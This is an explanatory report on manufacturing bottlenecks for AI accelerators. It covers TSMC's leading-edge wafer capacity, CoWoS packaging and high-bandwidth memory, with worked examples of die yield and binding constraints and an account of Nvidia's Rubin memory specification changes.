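# Shared manufacturing bottlenecks in AI chips: leading-edge wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory

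## What are accelerators made of, and which factory stages do they share with other chips?

An AI accelerator is a chip package that trains or runs AI models. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct MI series. Each package contains several pieces of silicon, from at least two companies' factories, side by side on a shared layer of wiring. These four companies design the accelerators but own none of the factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors and does most of the assembly. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. The memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

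Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip production, identifies three critical inputs to a frontier accelerator: processor silicon from the newest production lines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the two. Phone and PC makers compete for some of the factory stages that produce these inputs but don't need the others.

### From blank wafer to finished package

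Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines in the factory, or fab, build transistors and wiring on it layer by layer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch or deposit material according to the pattern, and repeat this dozens of times. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The projecting machine can expose about 858 square millimetres at once, which caps the size of a single die. This cap is called the reticle limit, after the plate that carries the pattern. Logic dies compute rather than store data, and a designer who wants more logic than fits under the reticle limit has to put several dies in one package.

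A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's leading-edge nodes are the N5, N3 and N2 families, also called the 5, 3 and 2 nanometre classes. The numbers no longer match any particular dimension on the chip, but each newer node fits more transistors into the same area or runs them on less power. Each family includes variants, such as N3E and N3P in the N3 family and 4N and 4NP, which Nvidia uses, in the N5 family. Capacity at one node can't automatically be used for another, but some of it can be shifted. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei described converting N5 tools to N3 work and sharing capacity among N7, N5 and N3.

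A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a circuit, so some dies fail. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. If a wafer carries 60 dies and 45 pass, the yield is 75 per cent. Defects reduce yield more when dies are large, because each defect wastes more silicon.

Memory makers produce DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones, on separate wafer lines that cannot make processors. To make HBM, they thin the DRAM dies, stack eight or twelve of them on a base die and connect them vertically through the silicon. The stack can sit beside the processor and feed it data much faster than a memory module elsewhere on the circuit board could. The base die is a logic chip, so the newest memory also uses some foundry capacity. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* attributes part of the demand for SF4, a 4-nanometre-class process at Samsung's foundry, to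 the logic dies in HBM4, the latest generation of HBM.

TSMC combines logic dies and HBM stacks in a process called CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. It places them on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board can carry (all silicon in some variants, mostly organic material in others). The interposers are still part of an uncut wafer at this point, which explains the "Chip-on-Wafer" in the name and why packaging capacity, like fab capacity, is measured in wafers per month. TSMC then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each assembly on a substrate, a small board of resin and copper layers that spreads the package's tiny contacts to a spacing the server's circuit board can accept. Specialist firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan make the substrates.

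Before assembly, probes check the logic dies and the memory makers test their stacks, because one bad stack can make a whole package unusable even if its other parts are good. If a package has ten parts and each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, only about 90 per cent of packages will work. After assembly, machines run each package under power and heat to find the defective ones. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as Amkor or ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, can do both the packaging and the testing.

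Epoch AI estimates that logic fabrication happens roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before, with the HBM in hand before packaging begins. A package that ships in mid-December therefore contains logic from late August and needed its memory by about 20 October. Epoch AI models these lags as ranges because they vary, but wafer output and accelerator shipments in a given quarter are still different batches of chips.

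### Which products use which stage

The accelerators on sale at the end of 2026 use two process nodes, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre (N3), and a third, N2, is arriving. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the 5-nanometre-class 4N and 4NP processes, according to Epoch AI, and Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 are also 5-nanometre chips. Their successors have nearly all moved to N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) places Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 on N3P, Google's TPU v7 on N3E, and TPU v8 also in the N3 family. AMD moved to N3 with its MI350, and its MI400 uses N2 for compute dies and N3 for supporting dies.

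Nvidia is still partway through the change. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outship Rubin over 2026. By October, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) was reporting a delay to Rubin's schedule. N5-family wafers are therefore still used for current accelerators, not only for older products.

Entries in the table name typical products at each stage.

| Stage | Nvidia accelerators | Google accelerators | Amazon accelerators | AMD accelerators | Server CPUs | Network chips | Phones and PCs |
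|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5/N4 wafers | Hopper, Blackwell | TPU v6 | Trainium2 | Earlier models | Nvidia Grace and others | Earlier switches | Older and mid-range models |
| N3 wafers | Rubin | TPU v7, v8 | Trainium3 | MI350; MI400 supporting dies | Nvidia Vera | NVLink 6, Tomahawk 6, Spectrum 6 | iPhone A17–A19, Mac M3–M5, Snapdragon 8 Elite |
| N2 wafers | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | MI400 compute dies | AMD Venice | Few or none so far | Newest flagship phones |
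| CoWoS | Yes | Yes, with some Intel packaging | Yes, with some Intel packaging | Yes | Rarely | Some | No |
| HBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| DRAM wafers | Through HBM | Through HBM | Through HBM | Through HBM | Yes, server memory | Small amounts | Yes |
| Substrates | Large | Large | Large | Large | Large | Large | PCs yes; phones mostly a simpler type |

The CoWoS and HBM rows are nearly empty on the right-hand side. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of its HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. There were also far more wafers at the 3-to-5-nanometre nodes (some 3.2 to 3.5 million) than CoWoS wafers (roughly 600,000).

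These figures are model estimates. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from revenue and assumed prices, and it leaves out parts that Google and Amazon may be holding in stock, so the accelerator shares are probably a little low, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent. The logic figure has changed since then. Chiam and colleagues expected AI products to take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026. That number covers only one node and includes the CPUs and network chips in AI servers, so the increase from 12 per cent is smaller than it looks. It is still large, and it comes from accelerators moving onto the node that phone and PC chips already used.

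Phones still brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 68 per cent for high-performance computing, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. The high-performance computing category includes accelerators, server and PC processors and network chips. The 3-nanometre node accounted for 33 per cent of wafer revenue, 5-nanometre for 28 per cent and 2-nanometre for 8 per cent.

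Memory production is also partly shared with other chips. Accelerators use almost all HBM, but HBM starts as DRAM wafers, as does the ordinary memory bought by phone makers and every other branch of electronics. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory.

AI servers also appear in several columns of the table. A rack of Rubin GPUs also holds Vera CPUs and NVLink 6 switches, and all three chips are made on N3. Each Vera CPU comes with 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, up from 512 GB for its predecessor, Grace. Accelerators therefore compete for these wafers partly with the other chips in their own racks.

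### Who runs each stage

According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC had 75 per cent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6 per cent and China's SMIC 5 per cent. For the second quarter, Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73 per cent, while the market research firm TrendForce put it at 72.5 per cent, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Both rankings combine old and new processes, which hides how concentrated the leading edge is. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced-node fabrication at about 90 per cent.

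Packaging has no comparable figure, because TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, but Chiam and colleagues note that ASE/SPIL and Amkor have taken on some of the work, and that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 GPUs for China. Intel sells a rival method called EMIB, which Google and Amazon use to differing degrees.

In the second quarter, the latest with a full set of shares, SK hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Three months earlier SK hynix had 58 per cent and Samsung 21 per cent. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The brokerage Bernstein, whose estimate 권 reported, put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. But Bernstein worked from Korean export statistics by region, which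 are a rough stand-in for company accounts. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) still had SK hynix leading supply in August. It is unclear which of the two is ahead at the end of 2026, but together with Micron they make practically all HBM.

The same three companies dominate DRAM as a whole. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives TrendForce's third-quarter shares as 37.8 per cent for Samsung, 28.7 for SK hynix and 20.6 for Micron. China's CXMT had reached 10 per cent by the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research, but it is not in the HBM ranking. Bernstein's estimates, compared with these DRAM revenues, imply that HBM brought in only about 12 per cent of Samsung's DRAM sales and 14 per cent of SK hynix's.

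### Why rivals end up in the same factories

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete hard with one another but still share a supplier, TSMC, because there are hardly any others at the leading edge. Chiam and colleagues count only Intel and Samsung as TSMC's competitors there. Both have working 2-nanometre-class processes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel's Panther Lake PC processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone chip were on the market in the first quarter of 2026. But the two firms made these chips for themselves, and the chips are much smaller than an accelerator's compute dies. Counterpoint Research still describes better yield on Samsung's 2-nanometre process as the key to winning advanced orders. Poor yield can be far more damaging for a die close to the reticle limit than for a phone chip.

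Switching foundries is also slow, because a chip is designed for one particular process and moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the physical layout. Wei told analysts in July that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. A customer's decision in 2026 to leave would affect chips made at the end of the decade.

Packaging makes customers more dependent on TSMC. On the company's October earnings call, covered in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), Wei said TSMC was producing packages five times the reticle limit in volume and that, in Wei's view, no other company could. As chief executive, Wei has good reason to say so, and the spread of EMIB suggests that customers are at least testing the claim. For now, the customer list supports Wei, who said on the same call that nearly every AI company works with TSMC and had said almost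 the same of CPU designers in July. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who interpreted the October call as an increasingly open assertion of TSMC's bargaining power.

There are exceptions. Tesla is having its AI5 and AI6 chips made at both Samsung and TSMC, and Samsung's foundry has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Neither had visibly raised Samsung's market share by the third quarter, when it fell from 6.9 to 6.4 per cent.

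Designers end up sharing memory production because they all want the same part. SK hynix says that Google and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, have picked HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, for their in-house chips, as Nvidia did for Blackwell Ultra. TrendForce identifies Nvidia as the largest source of HBM demand and Google as the fastest-growing.

### Full, promised and short

Capacity, utilisation and committed capacity describe how a shared factory limits its customers. Suppose a bakery sells boxed birthday cakes, and each needs a sponge, a tub of icing and a box. Its oven has a capacity of 100 sponges a day. If it bakes 95, its utilisation is 95 per cent. If a hotel has already contracted for 80 of tomorrow's sponges, those 80 are committed capacity. They haven't been baked yet, but a new customer can have at most 20.

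Suppose the bakery has 100 sponges, 90 tubs of icing and 70 boxes. It can sell only 70 cakes. Boxes are the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output if it alone increased. A second oven would not increase sales. Twenty more boxes would raise sales to 90, and then icing would be the constraint.

A chip factory's utilisation is the number of wafers it processes divided by its rated capacity, and it can exceed 100 per cent. Chiam and colleagues expected utilisation of TSMC's N3 process to pass that level in the second half of 2026, as the company got extra wafers out of its lines and moved some process steps to other fabs. Memory capacity is also committed, with long-term agreements that include price ceilings covering nearly half of the DRAM volumes customers buy, according to Evertiq's report of TrendForce's figures.

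The stage that limits output is harder to identify, because a factory can be full without being the bottleneck. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without dies would stand idle. Even when those lines are full, adding another would not produce more N3 accelerators without more N3 wafers.

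## How many accelerators does a given supply of wafers, packaging and memory allow?

To calculate how many accelerators a given supply allows, we first convert all three inputs into the same unit, finished packages. Logic and packaging capacity are measured in wafers and memory is measured in stacks, so each needs its own conversion. Logic is the hardest to convert because some of each wafer's silicon is lost at the edge and some to defects.

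### From wafers to usable dies

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, about 88 times the area of an 800 mm² die. Fewer than 88 fit, because dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second estimates how many dies the wafer's edge cuts through by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For the 800 mm² die, the formula gives 88.4 minus 23.6, or about 64 whole dies. For a 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, it gives 640. The large die loses 27 per cent of the wafer to the edge, compared with 9 per cent for the small one.

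Some dies will have defects. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−A × D). At an illustrative defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, an 800 mm² die (8 cm²) has a 45 per cent chance of being flawless, and a 100 mm² die has a 90 per cent chance. The wafer therefore produces about 29 flawless large dies, which cover a third of its area, or about 579 flawless small ones, which cover four fifths.

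Defects tend to cluster, and a cluster often ruins one die where scattered defects would have ruined several. The simple formula therefore slightly underestimates the share of large dies that work. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for chips split into several dies, uses (1 + DS/c)^(−c) instead, where a smaller c means stronger clustering. Setting c to 3 raises the 45 per cent in the example to 49. In the paper's calculations, defects accounted for more than half the manufacturing cost of a single-die 800 mm² chip at 5 nanometres, which implies that fewer than half of such chips were flawless. Foundries usually reduce defects as a process matures, so losses at that node are probably lower now.

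Some dies with defects can still be used. An accelerator die repeats the same compute block more than a hundred times, and designers include more blocks than the product needs so that the manufacturer can switch off faulty ones after testing. The die in Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 such blocks, but the main version of the product uses only 132. A defect in circuitry that every block relies on can still ruin the die, but usable yield can be well above the share of flawless dies. TSMC and its customers don't disclose usable yield, so Epoch AI assumes a range in its supply estimates, which use these same conversions.

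### The smallest of three numbers

With those conversions, the number of accelerators is the smallest of three quantities:

1. good logic dies ÷ logic dies per package
2. CoWoS wafers × good packages per wafer
3. HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package

Here is an example with invented round numbers. A company has 20,000 logic wafers for the year, with 64 dies on each. If 60 per cent of the dies are usable and each package takes two, it has enough logic for 384,000 packages. It also has 25,000 CoWoS wafers, which hold 14 packages each. At 98 per cent yield, that allows 343,000 packages. It has 2.4 million HBM stacks and needs eight per package, which allows 300,000. HBM is therefore the binding constraint and limits the company to 300,000 accelerators.

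The table changes one or two things at a time.

| Change to the example | Logic allows | CoWoS allows | HBM allows | Output | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384,000 | 343,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | HBM |
| 20% more logic wafers | 460,800 | 343,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | HBM |
| 20% more HBM | 384,000 | 343,000 | 360,000 | 343,000 | CoWoS |
| 20% more of both | 460,800 | 343,000 | 360,000 | 343,000 | CoWoS |
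| Twelve HBM stacks per package | 384,000 | 343,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | HBM |
| Everything in the package doubled, six packages per wafer | 192,000 | 147,000 | 150,000 | 147,000 | CoWoS |
| Eight DRAM layers per stack instead of twelve | 384,000 | 343,000 | 450,000 | 343,000 | CoWoS |

Twenty per cent more HBM raises output by only 14 per cent, because packaging capacity runs out first. Extra logic wafers add nothing in either case. The original 300,000 packages use 600,000 of the 768,000 good dies, and the other 168,000 go into storage. Under these conditions, a foundry that switched wafers from phone chips to accelerators would only increase the number of stored dies.

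The example simplifies packaging yield. A failed package wastes its logic dies and scarce memory as well as packaging capacity, so the 98 per cent should apply to all three quantities. The limits would then be about 376,000 for logic, 343,000 for CoWoS and 294,000 for HBM, which leaves their order unchanged.

A yield of 98 per cent is hard to reach with so many parts. In Feng and Ma's model, a package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks reaches that yield only if each bond to the interposer succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the final join to the substrate succeeds 99 per cent of the time. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) also accounts for tests that wrongly pass a defective die before assembly.

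### Bigger packages and more memory

New accelerators usually have more silicon and more memory than the ones they replace, so the same factories produce fewer of them. Packaging output falls most, because large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. A square interposer five times the reticle limit in area is about 65 mm on a side, and twelve fit on a 300 mm wafer in rows of two, four, four and two. (The edge approximation is too crude for shapes this large and gives only six.) At ten times the limit, only five fit, so doubling the area cuts the number of packages by more than half.

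A larger package can change which input is short. In the sixth row of the table, the designer doubles the package to four logic dies and sixteen HBM stacks. This halves the HBM limit to 150,000 accelerators, but packages per wafer fall from 14 to six, so CoWoS becomes the tighter limit, at 147,000. Those accelerators contain 588,000 logic dies, only 2 per cent fewer than the 600,000 in the original 300,000 accelerators. Unit counts from different generations are therefore a poor measure of computing power.

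Memory per chip has risen quickly too. In June 2026 DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research service, expected the HBM on each custom AI chip to rise from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB during the year. The memory needed for 300,000 chips at 192 GB is enough for only 200,000 at 288 GB. Nvidia's Rubin has about as much HBM per GPU as the generation before it, so Nvidia's additional demand for HBM in 2026 comes from the number of GPUs.

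### Why a shortage can take months to show

Epoch AI matches accelerators shipped in 2025 with logic wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025 and HBM supplied from about November 2024 to November 2025. This allows for lags of about 16 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging. Ignoring the lags causes the largest errors when production is growing fast.

Stockpiles make the timing even harder to interpret. Suppose the company in the example starts the year with 200,000 spare HBM stacks. It can run its packaging lines at full speed, starting 350,000 packages a year, which uses about 53,800 stacks a week. The memory makers deliver about 46,200 a week, so the company takes the rest from its stockpile, which lasts 26 weeks. Packages already in the pipeline keep shipments at the old rate for about another eight weeks. For about eight months, then, anyone watching shipments would conclude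 that packaging was the limit, although the company was using memory faster than it received it.

Stocks of logic dies can also speed up a recovery. If memory makers raise their deliveries, the company can use its stored dies at once, without waiting for new wafers. The increase would reach customers in about 8 weeks instead of 16, and for a while output could grow faster than wafer production.

### Changing the recipe

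The model assumes that every accelerator needs the same parts, which is nearly true over a few weeks. Over a longer period, designers can use less of whatever is scarce, although some changes take much longer than others.

Splitting a large die can save logic wafers. If a designer cuts the earlier 800 mm² die in two and adds 10 per cent to the area for the connections between the halves, as Feng and Ma assume, each half is 440 mm². At the same defect density of 0.1, a wafer then produces about 82 flawless halves, enough for 41 complete chips instead of 29. The gain would be smaller if faulty blocks could be switched off, because that rescues many of the large dies. The split chip also needs an extra bond and more interposer area, which worsens a packaging shortage. Designing a new die takes years, as does moving to another node.

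A designer can also avoid HBM. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX, a GPU for the early stages of answering a query, to use GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that GDDR7 would cost less than half as much per gigabyte. It put the chip's bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, at only about 2 terabytes a second (TB/s), compared with 20.5 TB/s for the regular Rubin as then planned. The Groq 3 chips that Nvidia offers alongside Rubin keep their working data on the processor. According to Wccftech, each has 150 TB/s of bandwidth but only 500 MB of memory. It would take 576 of them to hold what fits in one Rubin's HBM. Either design can take over part of an HBM accelerator's work, but neither can simply replace one.

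The speed requirement is much easier to change. Memory stacks vary in how fast they can run reliably, and manufacturers sort them into grades. If a customer accepts a slower grade, it can use some stacks that it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose 80 per cent of finished stacks meet the old requirement and 95 per cent meet the slower one. The same memory wafers then supply 19 per cent more acceptable stacks, which is enough to make CoWoS the limit in the worked example.

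#### Rubin's slower memory

This might explain why Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth in 2026. Nvidia now lists the GPU with 288 GB of HBM4 at 19.2 TB/s. That is about 13 per cent below the earlier figure of 22 TB/s, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had quietly edited the specification sheet.

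Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth and later raised the target to 22 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis. To reach it, Nvidia asked memory makers for data connections, or pins, that ran faster than the industry standard required. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims* gives the standard as 8 gigabits per second (Gbps) per pin and calculates that 10 Gbps produces 2.56 TB/s from each stack. Rubin has eight stacks, so 22 TB/s needs about 10.7 Gbps per pin. The reduced target of 19.2 TB/s needs about 9.4 Gbps, which is still faster than the standard.

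Signs of supply trouble appeared well before the change. In September 2025 TrendForce (2025) wrote that Nvidia might drop the speed upgrade, or use different grades in different products, if it could not get enough of the fast memory. By January all three memory makers had submitted new HBM4 samples to meet Nvidia's stricter requirements, according to TrendForce (2026). A month later TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Relax HBM4 Specs* (2026) cited a report by the news site ZDNet that SK hynix, with about 60 per cent of Nvidia's HBM4 allocation, had struggled to reach 11 Gbps in early tests. Samsung was closer to qualifying, but only about 60 per cent of the DRAM dies it was making for HBM4 worked, even before stacking. ZDNet's sources thought that Nvidia might buy 10.6 Gbps parts as well as the 11.7 Gbps ones it wanted, which would make supply easier for all three companies. SemiAnalysis also expected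 the first Rubin shipments to have bandwidth nearer 20 TB/s, because memory makers were struggling to meet the target.

Nvidia gives a different account. According to TecStudio, a representative told Wccftech that the earlier specifications were preliminary targets and the final ones show what the system sustains in volume production. In the reported remarks, the representative neither mentioned a memory shortage nor ruled one out.

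Two details suggest that HBM supply was not the only reason for the cut. Stacks running at 10.6 Gbps would have given Rubin 21.7 TB/s, almost the original figure, so the cut went much further than the compromise ZDNet's sources had in mind. Nvidia also reduced the speed of NVLink 6, the connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, and that speed does not depend directly on the HBM grade. Heat, power or signal quality might have limited both the memory and NVLink speeds, but Nvidia has not said so.

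Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) argues that the memory was already fast enough, since Samsung and SK hynix had announced 11.7 Gbps parts, and that Nvidia lowered the requirement so that more stacks would qualify. The claim about speed is weak, because an announced top speed doesn't show how many stacks reach it. The explanation for Nvidia's decision is plausible, and a lower requirement lets more stacks qualify whatever the reason for it, but no public figure shows how many more.

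The individual GPU kept its 288 GB, so this change did not reduce the number of stacks in each package. The eight-GPU version of Rubin may be an exception. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that its total memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB. That is about 250 GB per GPU, close to what seven of Rubin's 36 GB stacks would hold. If Nvidia is using seven stacks instead of eight, the same supply of HBM would equip about 14 per cent more of these GPUs.

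#### Less memory per chip

The case for a supply-driven redesign is stronger for LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM that sits beside Nvidia's Vera CPUs and is also used in phones. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), suppliers' early plans for 2027 gave Nvidia only about 60 per cent of the LPDDR5X it needed, so Nvidia decided to halve the amount on each Vera Rubin module in order to build more of them. Halving it raises the share of planned modules that the allocation could equip from about 60 per cent to about 120 per cent. TrendForce attributes the change to limited supply, not to a fall in demand. Nvidia's specification page still lists the full amount, up to 1.5 TB per CPU.

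Nvidia is considering something similar with HBM for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor. Until mid-2026 it planned to use HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, in stacks of twelve DRAM layers, and DRAMeXchange expected 384 GB per GPU. In August TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was also evaluating eight-layer stacks and a return to HBM4, because memory makers would have too few DRAM wafers to spare for HBM in 2027 and it was unclear how soon twelve-layer HBM4E would pass its tests or reach good yields. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* put the smallest design at 192 GB, the capacity of eight stacks of eight-layer HBM4.

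The last row of the table shows how much difference this can make. If the 2.4 million stacks in the example have twelve layers, they contain 28.8 million DRAM dies. The same dies would make 3.6 million eight-layer stacks, enough for 450,000 packages. CoWoS capacity would then limit output to 343,000 packages. The memory makers would also need 50% more base dies and enough equipment to assemble the additional stacks.

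Each GPU would have a third less memory, so a large AI model would have to be spread across more GPUs. TrendForce says Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory and its second is shipping more GPUs. Nvidia had not settled the design in August. At the end of October, Nexithon Technologies cited reports that Nvidia might use eight-layer HBM4 from the second quarter of 2027.

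## Why are TSMC's leading-edge wafers scarce?

Nvidia can sell Rubin with slower memory and may sell its successor with less memory, but both GPUs need logic dies from TSMC's leading-edge lines. Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 need dies from the same N3 process family. TSMC built up its N3 capacity when most demand came from phones and PCs, and it can't expand quickly now that AI companies want most of the output.

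### How accelerators converged on N3

TSMC began earning revenue from its N3 process in 2023. The first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues. Its successor, N3E, was cheaper because it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most expensive way of printing a pattern, on far fewer layers. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel used N3 for phone and PC processors, while most accelerators stayed on the N5 family. Accelerator designers had a reason to wait, because a new process usually has more defects and a large die is more likely to contain one.

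Then nearly all of them moved at about the same time. Google had TPU v7 in production during 2025. Wafers for Trainium3 started entering the fabs in early 2026, ahead of a large increase in output planned for the second half. Nvidia began ramping up Rubin the same year, and Google began the transition to TPU v8. AMD had already made the move with the MI350.

Each of these systems also needs other N3 chips. Rubin racks use N3 for their CPUs and switches, and are the first to use 3-nanometre signal processors for their optical links. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said HBM base dies also use N3. The next node, N2, was not ready to take much of this demand. It entered volume production only in the last quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

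Chiam and colleagues expected AI accelerators, their host CPUs and their network chips to take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. If total output stayed level, everyone else would get about two thirds fewer N3 wafers in 2027 than in 2026. If output grew by 30 per cent (an illustrative figure), they would still lose more than half. Some of that loss was planned, because phone makers were already due to move their best chips to N2, but Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up the move.

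In this model, phone makers also use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Phones and non-AI processors together account for the remaining 40 per cent or so of output, so total N3-family output must be at least a million wafers a year.

The process each accelerator uses is mostly public. But TSMC doesn't publish wafer numbers by node or customer, so the wafer counts and percentages come from SemiAnalysis's models of foundry output and chip shipments. These estimates date from March, before reports of a delay to Rubin. A delay would push some of the expected AI demand from 2026 into 2027.

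### What TSMC reports

TSMC publishes each node's share of its wafer revenue. The 5-nanometre figure includes the 4-nanometre variants, and therefore Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1bn | $33.7bn | $35.9bn | $40.2bn | $46.7bn |
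| N2, share of wafer revenue | – | – | – | 3% | 8% |
| N3 | 23% | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 37% | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 14% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

N3 overtook N5 in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) had relayed a forecast of this in September and linked it to Rubin. If wafers made up the same share of TSMC's sales in both years, N3 revenue roughly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while N5 revenue rose by about 7 per cent. The number of N3 wafers probably rose by less than N3 revenue, because prices also went up.

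High-performance computing rose from 55 per cent of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2025 to 68 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and contributed about four fifths of the revenue growth between the second and third quarters. This is consistent with AI demand filling N3, but the category is much wider than AI. TSMC said that high-performance computing made up 58 per cent of its revenue in 2025, while AI accelerators made up a percentage in the high teens. TSMC counts GPUs, custom AI chips and HBM controllers as AI accelerators, but not CPUs.

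None of these figures measures the unmet demand. On TSMC's July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand at 3 nanometres and below exceeded TSMC's supply by 30 to 50 per cent, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei refused to give a number but called the gap "very big".

By October the gap between supply and demand was still large, and customers were still raising their requests. 郑 reported that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) gives a firmer outlook from the same call, with supply tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC says that, by its own estimate, demand exceeds supply even after allowing for data-centre construction, electricity and customers' finances. The company has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but admitting a shortage also gives customers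 a reason to try Intel or Samsung.

### Why the lines run full, and sometimes over

Most of the cost of a leading-edge fab is fixed. TSMC pays for the building and machines whether or not it uses them, so it has a strong reason to keep every production line full.

Suppose a fab can make 10,000 wafers a month. Its fixed costs are $100 million a month, each wafer needs another $2,000 of materials and power, and customers pay $18,000 per wafer. At full output the fab makes a profit of $60 million a month, but at 70 per cent it makes only $12 million. A 30 per cent drop in volume therefore removes 80 per cent of the profit, and each extra wafer on an underused line would add $16,000.

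TSMC's results follow the same pattern. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said in January that price rises over the last few years had only covered inflation in TSMC's costs. He credited its higher profitability to high utilisation, getting more wafers from existing fabs and shifting capacity between nodes. New lines lower profitability until they fill up. 张's report of the October call attributes a fall in gross margin, from 67.7 to 66.4 per cent, mainly to the start-up of N2.

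A fab can exceed 100 per cent utilisation because its rated capacity is a planning figure rather than a physical maximum. The rating is based on an assumed mix of products, number of steps per wafer and amount of time lost to maintenance and repairs. If engineers shorten repairs or send some steps elsewhere, the line can finish more wafers than it is rated for.

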